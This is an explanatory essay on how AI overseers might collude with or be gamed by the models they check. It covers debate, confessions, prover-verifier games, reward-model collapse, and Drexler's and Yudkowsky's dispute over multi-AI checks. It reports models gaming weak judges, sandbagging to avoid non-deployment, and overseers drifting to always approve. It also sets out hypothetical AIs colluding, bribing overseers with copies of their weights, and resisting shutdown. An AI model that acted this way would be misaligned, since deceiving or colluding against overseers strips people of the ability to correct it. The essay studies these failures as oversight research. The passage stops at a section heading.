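Bob may also fail to expose a lie because he can't locate it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the claim is false. Alice then divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, which neither debater can do. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Bob's failure would look the same as collusion to a judge.

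In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate the probability that each statement is true instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a statement and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she is right about the direction. With ten intervals and no way to tell which contains the factor, Bob can give each statement a one in ten chance of being false. He is then probably off by only a tenth on whichever statement Alice picks. If she repeats the trick on smaller intervals, he is off by about a hundredth, so she earns very little by hiding the flaw.

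However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those that small changes in these probabilities can't overturn. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do is stable, because a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be flawed without changing the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the argument is stable and the debaters can answer each sub-question, Alice almost always answers correctly once both players are close to their best strategies. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

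The proof assumes a zero-sum game, in which Bob wants Alice to lose. If both players also value a joint scheme that depends on Alice's lie going unexposed, the game is no longer zero-sum and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Training debaters

Google DeepMind has since trained a large model through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used one set of weights for both players. As Alice, the model solved hard maths problems, and as Bob, it argued that Alice's solutions were wrong. A weaker model, which the researchers left unchanged throughout, voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the practice of training on an AI judge's scores.)

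Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers instead. The gain is small, but with Bob she also stayed near her peak as training continued. That helps when there is no answer key, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

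Sharing weights didn't stop the two players from competing. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it may have cut short some useful objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it. They contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

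Kenton and colleagues also prompted the model to be misaligned. Training still made it more accurate, and its accuracy peaked higher with debate than without. This is some evidence that opposing rewards can overcome a prompt to be misaligned, but it is weaker evidence about collusion, because two copies have no obvious incentive to let a wrong answer to a maths problem through.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles without training them. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs, mainly by cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising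 them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. If that holds more widely, a colluding copy acting as the critic could remove most of the benefit of debate by withholding a single objection.

The judge can be a weak point even when both debaters are trying to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference between human and AI judges described in its title, and it proposes panels of several judges. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that small errors by the judge can disproportionately damage what a model learns. It also shows that a model can learn less well from opponents than from cooperating agents, and it recommends more work on cooperation. Cooperation may be better for learning, but it would give the agents even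 less reason to expose each other.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model with a separate reward for honesty and no opponent. The model first answers a request as usual. A second message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so during training the model can cheat, admit it, and receive both rewards.

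*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers at OpenAI expect honesty to earn more reward than lying when a model confesses. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task, where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more. In its confession, the model might again have a 50% chance of fooling the grader by denying the trick. But telling the truth is now easy, because the model can show how it cheated. If the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

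To test this, the researchers trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted these labels. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted almost every failure.

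OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its misbehaviour. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often it misbehaved as well as how often it failed to confess. Most missed confessions came from real confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, so they might remain useful if written reasoning becomes harder to read.

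The most worrying failure came in a later training run, on a test where the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. On this test, unlike most others, full confessions appeared to become less common after training. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found mostly borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the limit. An overseer looking for hidden goals would need to know that motive. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may be honest only about what people think to ask, and that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

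### What a separate reward can do

The same weights write both the answer and the confession, which Barak and colleagues count as an advantage. While confessing, the model can draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They haven't yet tested whether this access makes a model better at confessing its own faults than at describing another model's.

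Confessions also avoid a weakness of debate, in which two copies that make the same choice cancel each other's reward for exposing a fault. One copy's confession doesn't reduce another's reward, so all of them can be rewarded for confessing. Suppose the grader accepts a true confession 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1. Confessing then earns 0.4 more on average, so the model gains from lying only if a hidden scheme is worth more than 0.4 to it. Two debaters certain to make the same choice would stay silent if the scheme had any positive value to them.

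The margin depends on the grader, however. An admission is easy to check because the grader knows where to look. To check a report that nothing went wrong, the grader has to search the whole answer, which is the task that was too hard to begin with. The margin shrinks as models get better at predicting which denials the grader will accept. If the grader accepted 88% of false denials, a scheme worth just over 0.02 would be enough.

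A separate reward also can't guarantee that the model cares only about that reward. Training never penalises the model for confessing, but the developer wants confessions so it can find and correct bad behaviour. A model with a long-term plan would expect the developer to stop the plan if it confessed, and it would still have that plan when writing the confession. The chef's letter couldn't test this, because the model lost nothing by admitting that it had miscounted its words.

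## Training a separate checker alongside the model

A developer can also give the overseer its own weights and train it alongside the model it checks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with two language models. A large prover writes solutions to maths problems, and a much smaller verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers wanted the prover's solutions to be legible, meaning easy to check, and the small verifier stood in for a person less capable than the AI.

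Ideally the pair would have both completeness and soundness. Completeness means the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Neural networks achieve neither perfectly, so the experiment measured how close training could bring the pair to both.

### One round of the game

Each round starts with training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong according to an answer key. The verifier scores both, and training adjusts it to score the right one higher. In the first round, the wrong solutions are the prover's ordinary mistakes.

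The researchers then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover, whose prompt randomly assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. In both roles it should convince the verifier, but the helpful prover should do so with a correct solution and the sneaky prover with an incorrect one. The prover writes a batch of solutions, which the verifier scores. Any solution that scores no higher than the batch average gets a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, the reward is the difference between its score and the average, made negative if the solution's correctness doesn't match the role. Suppose the helpful prover's four solutions score 3, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. The first gets 2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the others get −1 each.

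The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original weights, so only the collected solutions carry over. Tricks that worked in one round become training examples in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The tricks became subtler in later rounds. One early solution that fooled the verifier discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating. A later one answered a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

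### What the rounds achieved

OpenAI's 2024 summary of its research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, describes a prover and a verifier from the GPT-4 family that worked on grade-school maths. The prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them.

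In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the rounds progressed, until they matched their accuracy on the starting model's solutions. This training left the prover itself less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correct answers.

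People found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch, but this evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results.

The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to deceive it, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round, though each was limited to 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round four.

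### What the game keeps separate

The two models have different weights, sizes and rewards, and they train on different halves of the problem set. But they share a model family, and before the game both had some further training on similar maths data, including human-written derivations. An answer key can correct an error that both models learned from this shared background, but only on questions that have one.

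A verifier as large as the prover did worse than a smaller one. It didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. This counts against using a near-copy of the trained model as overseer, even though a near-copy is more likely to share that model's knowledge.

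Kim and Lee separated the models further by using models from different developers, with a Llama model as the prover and a smaller Qwen model as the verifier. They also split the prover's job between a solver, which learned only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrote the solver's solution in a form the verifier could check. The translator's accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. They didn't test legibility on people. They also didn't try a verifier from the prover's own family, so the result can't show whether using two developers helped. A drawback of splitting the job is that the translator's proof may not reflect how the solver reached its answer, so a solver with a hidden aim could keep that aim out of the text people read.

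The sneaky role protects against a deceptive prover only if the prover tries its hardest in that role. If it withholds its most effective deceptions, the verifier never trains on them. This problem, called exploration hacking, also threatens debate.

### Freezing the overseer

The simplest schedule is to train the overseer once and then leave it alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this case mathematically, for an overseer that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones:

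reward = P(correct answer) + P(wrong answer that the overseer accepts)

The set of wrong answers that the overseer accepts never changes, but the model can learn to produce them more often. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. If training changes these figures to 30% and 65%, the average reward rises to 0.95 even though the model is right much less often.

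In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the scores of a frozen reward model, and the models got worse at maths while their reward rose nearly to its maximum. The reward model was 89% accurate on a standard test and was given the reference answer to each problem. Even so, a small Llama model's average on five maths tests fell from 38.5% to 24.8%, and a Qwen model fell from 74.1% to 30.8% on one of those tests, a set of grade-school problems.

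A better overseer helps but does not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two frozen overseers. When the overseer agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time, the trained model peaked at step 200 and then declined. With an overseer that agreed 92% of the time, the model kept improving to the end of the run, although some of the credit it gained was still for work the panel rejected.

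Another remedy is to check the model's answers against the true answers at some training steps, instead of relying on the flawed overseer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), doing this at one step in ten was mostly enough when the overseer's errors would only have stalled progress. When the errors would have made the model collapse, the check was needed at one step in two.

If the overseer is frozen, the two models can't adapt to each other, because only one of them changes. The trained model can still exploit the overseer by learning to give wrong answers that score well.

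### Retraining the overseer in turns

Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training the prover with the verifier frozen and retraining the verifier on the prover's output. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied a similar schedule over four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human evaluators. In each round, the large model compared pairs of the trained model's latest answers. A much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons and then supplied the rewards.

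In the first round, training the model far from its starting point eventually drove its true score below zero, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive. Improvements flattened after three rounds, though, and a little gaming remained under all settings.

The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the trained model from its original weights each round. Models that continued training from their latest weights often couldn't unlearn earlier tricks. Kirchner and colleagues' game also restarts the prover and keeps examples from earlier rounds.

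This schedule works because someone outside the pair labels the trained model's newest outputs. Without those labels, the overseer could not learn to detect the model's latest trick. The overseer is not updated between rounds of labelling, so the model can game it until the next round.

### Updating both together

If the overseer learns at every step, a trick that fools it has less time to spread. Hong and colleagues' own method, Cooper, updates the reward model continuously. A simple program finds a correct solution among the trained model's attempts, and an assistant model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite. The program misses many correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

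With this method, the Llama model averaged 42.7%, versus 24.8% with the frozen reward model. Training on the program's verdicts alone gave 42.2%, so most of the benefit may come from having a reliable outside check. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found that joint updating beat freezing on all five of its benchmarks. The frozen overseer's error rate rose as the trained model improved.

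Updating the overseer and the model together can fail badly when the overseer's scores are the only training signal. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Cohere to follow detailed instructions. Before training, a separate model broke each request into a checklist. The overseer answered yes or no to each item, and the reward was based on the share of yeses. In some runs, the same weights served as both the model and the overseer. Training could then raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the overseer say yes more often, and nothing in the reward favoured improving the answers. Without safeguards, the model drifted towards approving everything, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse".

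They measured the results on a test whose requirements a program can check exactly:

| Overseer during training | Training steps | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI | 200 | 82.4% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI | 200 | 84.0% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
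| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |

The frozen copy couldn't become more lenient, but the model learned nothing from it. OpenAI's models were much better overseers, but they were also larger and better at following instructions, so their advantage may have come from capability rather than their separate origin.

The safeguards consisted of training the overseer on examples with known labels and on recent answers it had judged consistently, and penalising it for saying yes to items in answers that had failed overall. They prevented the collapse, but the self-checking model still gained far less than the models with outside overseers.

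Joint training has other ways to fail:

- An overseer that accepts every answer gives every answer the same reward. As *Sci-CoE* (2026) points out, the average reward is then high, but training can't tell good reasoning from bad.
- An overseer can also learn to reject almost everything. In *CoVerRL* (2026), this happened to a system that had no answer key and treated the majority answer as correct. Its accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Giving the overseer equal numbers of positive and negative examples, along with a different training algorithm, prevented this.
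- A model that both writes and judges can settle on empty answers, which are easy to judge, or on middling scores that are never badly wrong. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, designed their rewards to rule out both. Their jointly trained model then solved up to 8.7% more coding problems on the first attempt than one with standard training.

### Settling without intent

An overseer that has collapsed into always approving passes bad work and earns a high reward for it. This resembles collusion, but it can happen without the overseer or the model it oversees recognising a mistake or wanting to hide one. Training made approval more likely because approval raised the reward, and a fully collapsed overseer would be just as likely to approve wrong answers from an unrelated model.

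This makes the collapse fairly easy to detect. A developer can give the overseer a set of answers known to be right or wrong and see whether it still tells them apart. Hong and colleagues tested their reward model this way throughout training, and its accuracy stayed close to 89.7%. A colluding overseer could pass the same test by judging ordinary answers honestly and making exceptions only for the faults it is colluding to hide.

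*PROVE* (2026) describes a drift that comes closer to collusion. At first, its AI agents never accepted work without a supporting log. When an agent rejected work for lacking one, it was usually told that its verdict was wrong. After this correction, the agent often wrote itself a note relaxing the rule, accepted the next piece of work without a log, and was rewarded. By the sixth episode, every untrained agent had done this at least once. The paper calls this collusion, but an agent that skips the log may not know whether the work is bad. Among untrained agents, 58% of these corrections led to an unsupported acceptance. Training the agents to rely on verified evidence cut that share to 4%.

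Outside labels can also reduce deliberate collusion. In October 2026, Rivera and colleagues reported that retraining an overseer on one known kind of collusion removed most of the other kinds. Three of the four methods they tried cut the average rate across the kinds it wasn't trained on from 91% to between 14% and 20%.

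## Drexler's case for many separate systems and Yudkowsky's objection

A developer who relies on one overseer has no other check if that overseer covers for the trained model. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes using many AI systems that differ from one another, so that a scheme would succeed only if all of them joined it. Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology, wrote the report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He had discussed the idea around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it. He posted an expanded version online in 2022 and restated the case in 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

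Drexler responds to the common claim that AI systems much more capable than people would inevitably collude, and that people would therefore gain nothing by having one check another. His main example is the oracle, a system that only answers questions. People might want an oracle's help with AI safety, but they couldn't be sure its answers were honest. Drexler wants to get trustworthy answers from a group of oracles, none of which is trustworthy alone.

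### What makes collusion fragile

The 2019 report lists five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. The later versions add a sixth, limited communication.

- Many systems. The more there are, the more of them a scheme has to include.
- Sensitivity to defectors. The scheme fails unless every system takes part. If one overseer reports the malformed username, the company can withdraw the login program.
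- Diversity. The systems have different histories and, in some cases, opposing objectives. One might write programs while another looks for faults in them.
- Limited communication. Information passes only through channels that the designers chose.
- One-off decisions. Each system decides once and sees little of what the others do, so it can't return a favour or punish a betrayal.
- Patchy knowledge. The systems don't all know the facts that a scheme would depend on, such as who else is checking the program.

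Drexler argues that developers would want most of this anyway. Several competing designers produce better proposals than one, and a varied group of critics catches more mistakes. A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier tasks gives more stable results and can't build up a relationship with another system. The 2022 version adds that the systems don't need a shared clock, and that without one they would struggle to time a joint action. None of the versions lists a reward for exposing other systems. The closest item is opposing objectives, which two-player debate also uses.

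By 2025 the proposal looked much like a human organisation. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, competing models propose plans, and people choose a plan with advice from competing AI critics. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor budgets, deadlines and compliance with rules, and report to people.

Developers haven't always found diversity as natural as Drexler expected. Anthropic's main monitor for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is an earlier Claude model. A reader of the 2022 post doubted that several of the conditions were practical. The reader argued that large language models are trained on much the same text, so their knowledge is similar, and that designers can't easily limit communication between models that work over the internet. Drexler replied that each objection shows only that one safeguard might fail in some systems.

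### What twenty overseers add

Suppose 20 overseers read the login program and all notice the fault, but each has only a 0.1 probability of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the chance of at least one report is about 0.88. A group of very unreliable overseers can therefore be fairly reliable. But if all 20 always decide alike, the chance of a report is 0.1, the same as with a single overseer.

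Most real groups would fall somewhere in between. If the overseers come from four model families, and members of a family always decide alike, the developer has in effect four overseers, and the chance of a report is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. Or suppose that half the time, something in the overseers' common training determines the whole group's decision, still with a 0.1 chance of a report, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance is then 0.49, and adding overseers could not raise it above 0.55. Separation helps only to the extent that it makes decisions independent. Drexler accepted this for copies, writing in 2022 that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information.

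The 0.88 also depends on the developer acting on a single report, which may be impractical because honest overseers make mistakes. If each of the 20 wrongly objected to 2% of sound programs, about a third of sound programs would get at least one objection. Requiring three reports would cut false alarms to under 1% of sound programs, but would also cut the chance of catching the real fault from 0.88 to 0.32.

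Adding systems can also make collusion easier. Another reader pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, because adding members makes a scheme harder if any one of them can stop it by exposing it, but easier if it needs only some of them, as a coup does. Suppose each system would independently join a scheme with probability 0.2, and any three could carry it out before the others could stop them. The chance of finding at least three willing systems is 6% in a group of five and 79% in a group of 20.

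### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks this kind of scheme would stop working once the systems were capable enough. Replying to Drexler in 2022, he asked readers to imagine 20 systems much smarter than people, each of which does better if they all cooperate than if they all betray one another. Their designers have set up incentives that seem to make betrayal the best choice. Yudkowsky argues that the systems would see that following those incentives leaves them all worse off. They would look for a way to cooperate and might find one the designers had never thought of.

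Yudkowsky also suggested that each system might model how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. FairBot, the program that cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will, is a simple version of this. The systems Yudkowsky described could use probabilities instead of a proof, and they wouldn't need to share a goal.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI with the hidden goal of filling the universe with staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI with the hidden goal of making paperclips checks the designs. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. It doesn't need to know the checker's goal, as long as the checker can verify that the commitment is real. For readers who doubt that such commitments are possible, Yudkowsky offers a cruder version, in which the design contains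 code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker can see what this code would do, but it is hidden from human inspectors.

Humans can't join the bargain because they can't verify that the AIs will keep to it. To cooperate conditionally with a superintelligence, a person would need to predict reliably what it will do, and Yudkowsky thinks people can't reason well enough about its code to do that. If they could, he added, they wouldn't need 20 systems, because they could negotiate with one or build one that they knew would cooperate. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response partly to Yudkowsky, describes how artificial general intelligences (AGIs, roughly AIs that can do most of what people can) might respect checks and balances among themselves and still act towards humans like a government that nobody can restrain.

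If Yudkowsky is right, an overseer's chance of reporting depends on what it expects the others to do, so it isn't fixed at 0.1. Suppose that an overseer earns 1 for a report, that one report ruins the scheme, and that each overseer's share of a successful scheme is worth *s*. If an overseer expects each of the other 19 to report independently with probability 0.1, it gives the scheme a 0.9¹⁹ chance of surviving, or about 0.135. Silence is then the better choice only if *s* is greater than 7.4. But if the overseer has verified that the others will stay silent as long as it does, *s* only has to exceed 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. When *s* is above 1, universal silence and universal reporting are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the overseers expect of each other.

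Drexler's conditions are meant to keep the systems uncertain about one another, and mutual modelling would remove that uncertainty. Drexler argued that systems able to infer a great deal about the world from very little information would also infer that other systems unlike themselves exist, including judges and competitors, and would conclude that collusion is too risky. That seems right if they can work out that the others exist but not what the others will do. Drexler doesn't explain why systems that can infer so much wouldn't work out both.

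### The demand for explicit assumptions

Drexler's main reply is that his critics bear the burden of proof. He claims only that developers *can* build groups of systems that don't collude, so describing a different group that would collude doesn't refute him. He thinks a critic would need something like a theorem to reject the whole approach. Yudkowsky answers that nobody will produce a formal proof, since there must be some possible set of 20 superintelligences in which one betrays the rest. He is asking which systems current training methods would produce before it is too late.

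Drexler drew support from *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), in which Paul Christiano objects that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. Christiano illustrates some of them with a game. Every day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie. A successful thief earns 1, but if the other agent intervenes, the intervener earns 1 and the thief loses 2. Since an agent always gains by stopping a theft, it seems that neither will ever steal a cookie.

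However, suppose each agent can commit to stopping the other only if the other would stop it. Both can then steal a cookie every day. If the designer rules out commitments, the agents can still punish interference one day by interfering the next. Even if they meet only once, they may be able to coordinate by talking, reading each other's reasoning or running simulations of each other. Christiano didn't know whether there were other ways to collude.

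Even so, he doubted that ordinary training would produce agents that behave like this, because training compares actions in situations that have already come up. If the other agent is stealing a cookie and stopping it earns a reward of 1, training favours stopping it, even if a reputation for interfering would lose the agent more reward later. This follows from a mathematical guarantee that, over many rounds, the trained system does at least as well as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. If an overseer is rewarded for reporting faults, training should therefore favour a version that reports more of them.

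The guarantee covers only convex problems, where small improvements always lead towards the best solution, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano acknowledged that the process might produce a system that is itself an agent with goals, and that this agent could collude even though the training process has no tendency to. He also wouldn't rely on several agents with conflicting long-term goals to do anything except pursue some compromise between those goals. He and Yudkowsky largely agree about agents of that kind.

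Much therefore depends on whether a capable overseer has to be such an agent, and Drexler argues that it doesn't. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version could have the same narrow goal. The usual argument that AIs will seek power applies to goals about the future, because almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A system with a small, short task would only waste effort by acquiring them, and training can discourage this. Such a system would have no use for half the universe, so offering it that share would not persuade it to collude.

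Drexler's reasoning holds for systems like the translator, and Yudkowsky's holds for agents that have lasting goals and can verify one another's commitments. Current AI overseers don't fit either description well. They are general-purpose models, often trained to complete long tasks, so a developer can't assume they have no goals beyond the current question. But they also can't verify one another's commitments by reading weights. Most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' games cooperated with similar players without verifying anything, which suggests that collusion may not require the abilities Yudkowsky describes.

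Yudkowsky granted that training might produce fairly weak systems that fail to cooperate, but he asked what people would do with them if someone else could build much stronger systems six months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at engineering design, planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences before the stronger systems arrived.

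Yudkowsky also thinks overseers are dangerous because, to catch deception, an AI has to reason about other minds and how they deceive, which is the skill he would least like an untrusted AI to have. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds at all. He expected this to fail too, but thought it had a better chance than a group of AIs monitoring each other. His plan would need a tool that reliably detects what an AI is thinking about, and such a tool would also make Drexler's overseers easier to trust.

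### Whether different goals make AIs rivals

A reader of the 2022 post defended Drexler on other grounds, arguing that AIs with different long-term goals would each want to remake the universe in their own way, and only one could succeed. The reader concluded that their contest would be zero-sum, so any alliance would last only until one AI was strong enough to overpower the other.

Another reader, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, gave a counterexample. Suppose two AIs can either wait, which gives people time to switch them both off, or kill everyone and toss a coin for the universe. An AI that gets the universe scores 1, and otherwise it scores 0:

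| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second AI gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum or constant-sum game, the two AIs' scores would add up to the same total in every row. Here the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each AI and being switched off is worth 0, so both prefer to cooperate even though they want opposite results from the coin. To make the game zero-sum, each AI would have to dislike its rival's victory as much as it wants its own. The scores would then be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for being switched off. The coin toss would also be worth 0 on average, so neither AI would gain by cooperating.

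The second reader is right that AIs that will later fight over the universe still have a common interest in not being switched off first. The first reader replied that he hadn't assumed people could switch the AIs off. He saw people as a third player, and thought an AI was as likely to side with them as with another AI. He also expected AIs that partly share human values to join forces, since their flaws would differ and some might cancel out. This argument is more promising, but it no longer relies on the contest being zero-sum. It requires at least some AIs to be partly aligned already, or people to offer a deal that an AI would trust.

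Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might betray another whose goals were exactly opposite to its own, but he thought nobody knows how to give AIs goals that precisely. Two-player debate gives the players opposite rewards, but this doesn't guarantee they will have opposite goals.

The table also leaves out an option that people could add, which is to guarantee an AI a reward for exposing the plan. A reward worth 0.6 to the AI would be better than a coin toss worth 0.5.

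### Paying for reports

Economists have studied the same choice in human organisations. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) analyses an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's reports. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, while the principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

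If secret payments are impossible, the principal can get honest reports at very little cost by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. But the principal will want to pay the worker less when there are more faults, which gives the worker a reason to bribe the engineer. If the two can make secret payments, the engineer's reports in this example become worthless, and the principal does better not to hire an engineer. Tirole cites studies of two French public organisations in which foremen mostly sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own workshops.

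The principal can do better when the supervisor finds hard evidence, which it can hide but not forge, as in Tirole's 1986 model. The principal can then pay the supervisor for evidence of bad work. The agent won't offer a bribe larger than what it would lose from a report, so the supervisor reports the evidence when the reward exceeds that loss. If a report would cost the agent 10, a reward of 11 is enough.

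Extending the model to many supervisors supports Drexler's case in another way. Suppose 20 supervisors hold the same evidence and each would earn 1 for reporting it. The agent would have to pay at least 20 to silence them all, which is more than the 10 it stands to lose. This works even if none of the supervisors is honest, but it assumes that the agent has to pay each one separately. If the login program's fault gives every overseer a way into the company's systems, the trained model can offer that benefit to 20 overseers without giving up more than it would for one.

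Instead of money, an AI could offer its overseer lenient reviews of the overseer's own work, computing time, or a copy of the overseer's weights stored where the developer can't delete them. If the AI helps produce training data, it could promise examples that would preserve the overseer's goals. Yudkowsky's staple-maker offers a share of what it expects to gain.

Most of these promises would be hard to enforce, as they are in human organisations, where Tirole thinks most secret transfers are favours rather than cash. Long relationships make such promises easier to keep, and he suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and some civil servants regularly change posts. A developer could similarly assign overseers at random and erase their memory after each review. This would make it harder to return a favour later, but an overseer would still have an interest in a scheme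 that benefits everyone involved when it succeeds.

High rewards for reports can also backfire if the supervisor can forge evidence. It could then collect the reward by accusing an innocent agent, or demand something from the agent in return for not doing so. Critics in debate training have already learned to win with spurious objections. A developer would therefore want to reward only evidence that people can check. Anyone can check a malformed username by typing it into the login page and seeing whether it works, but people may be unable to check an overseer's warning that a long research plan is subtly flawed.

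## Karnofsky's plan to vary how overseers are trained

A developer who accepts Drexler's case for diversity still has to decide how to make the overseers differ. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, considers this choice for an imagined company, Magma. Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI that could automate and greatly speed up scientific and technological progress. It has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. If Magma holds back altogether, a less careful company may go first, so it needs overseers before it has any AI it fully trusts.

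Magma would use a range of AI systems with different abilities and incentives, an arrangement Karnofsky calls checks and balances. Some would look for deception in the trained model's answers, while others would search for security holes or for inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Karnofsky notes that an AI may do this better than a person because it may think like the model it checks. Making the overseers too different from that model could remove this advantage, as the informed oversight problem suggests.

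### Ways to make overseers differ

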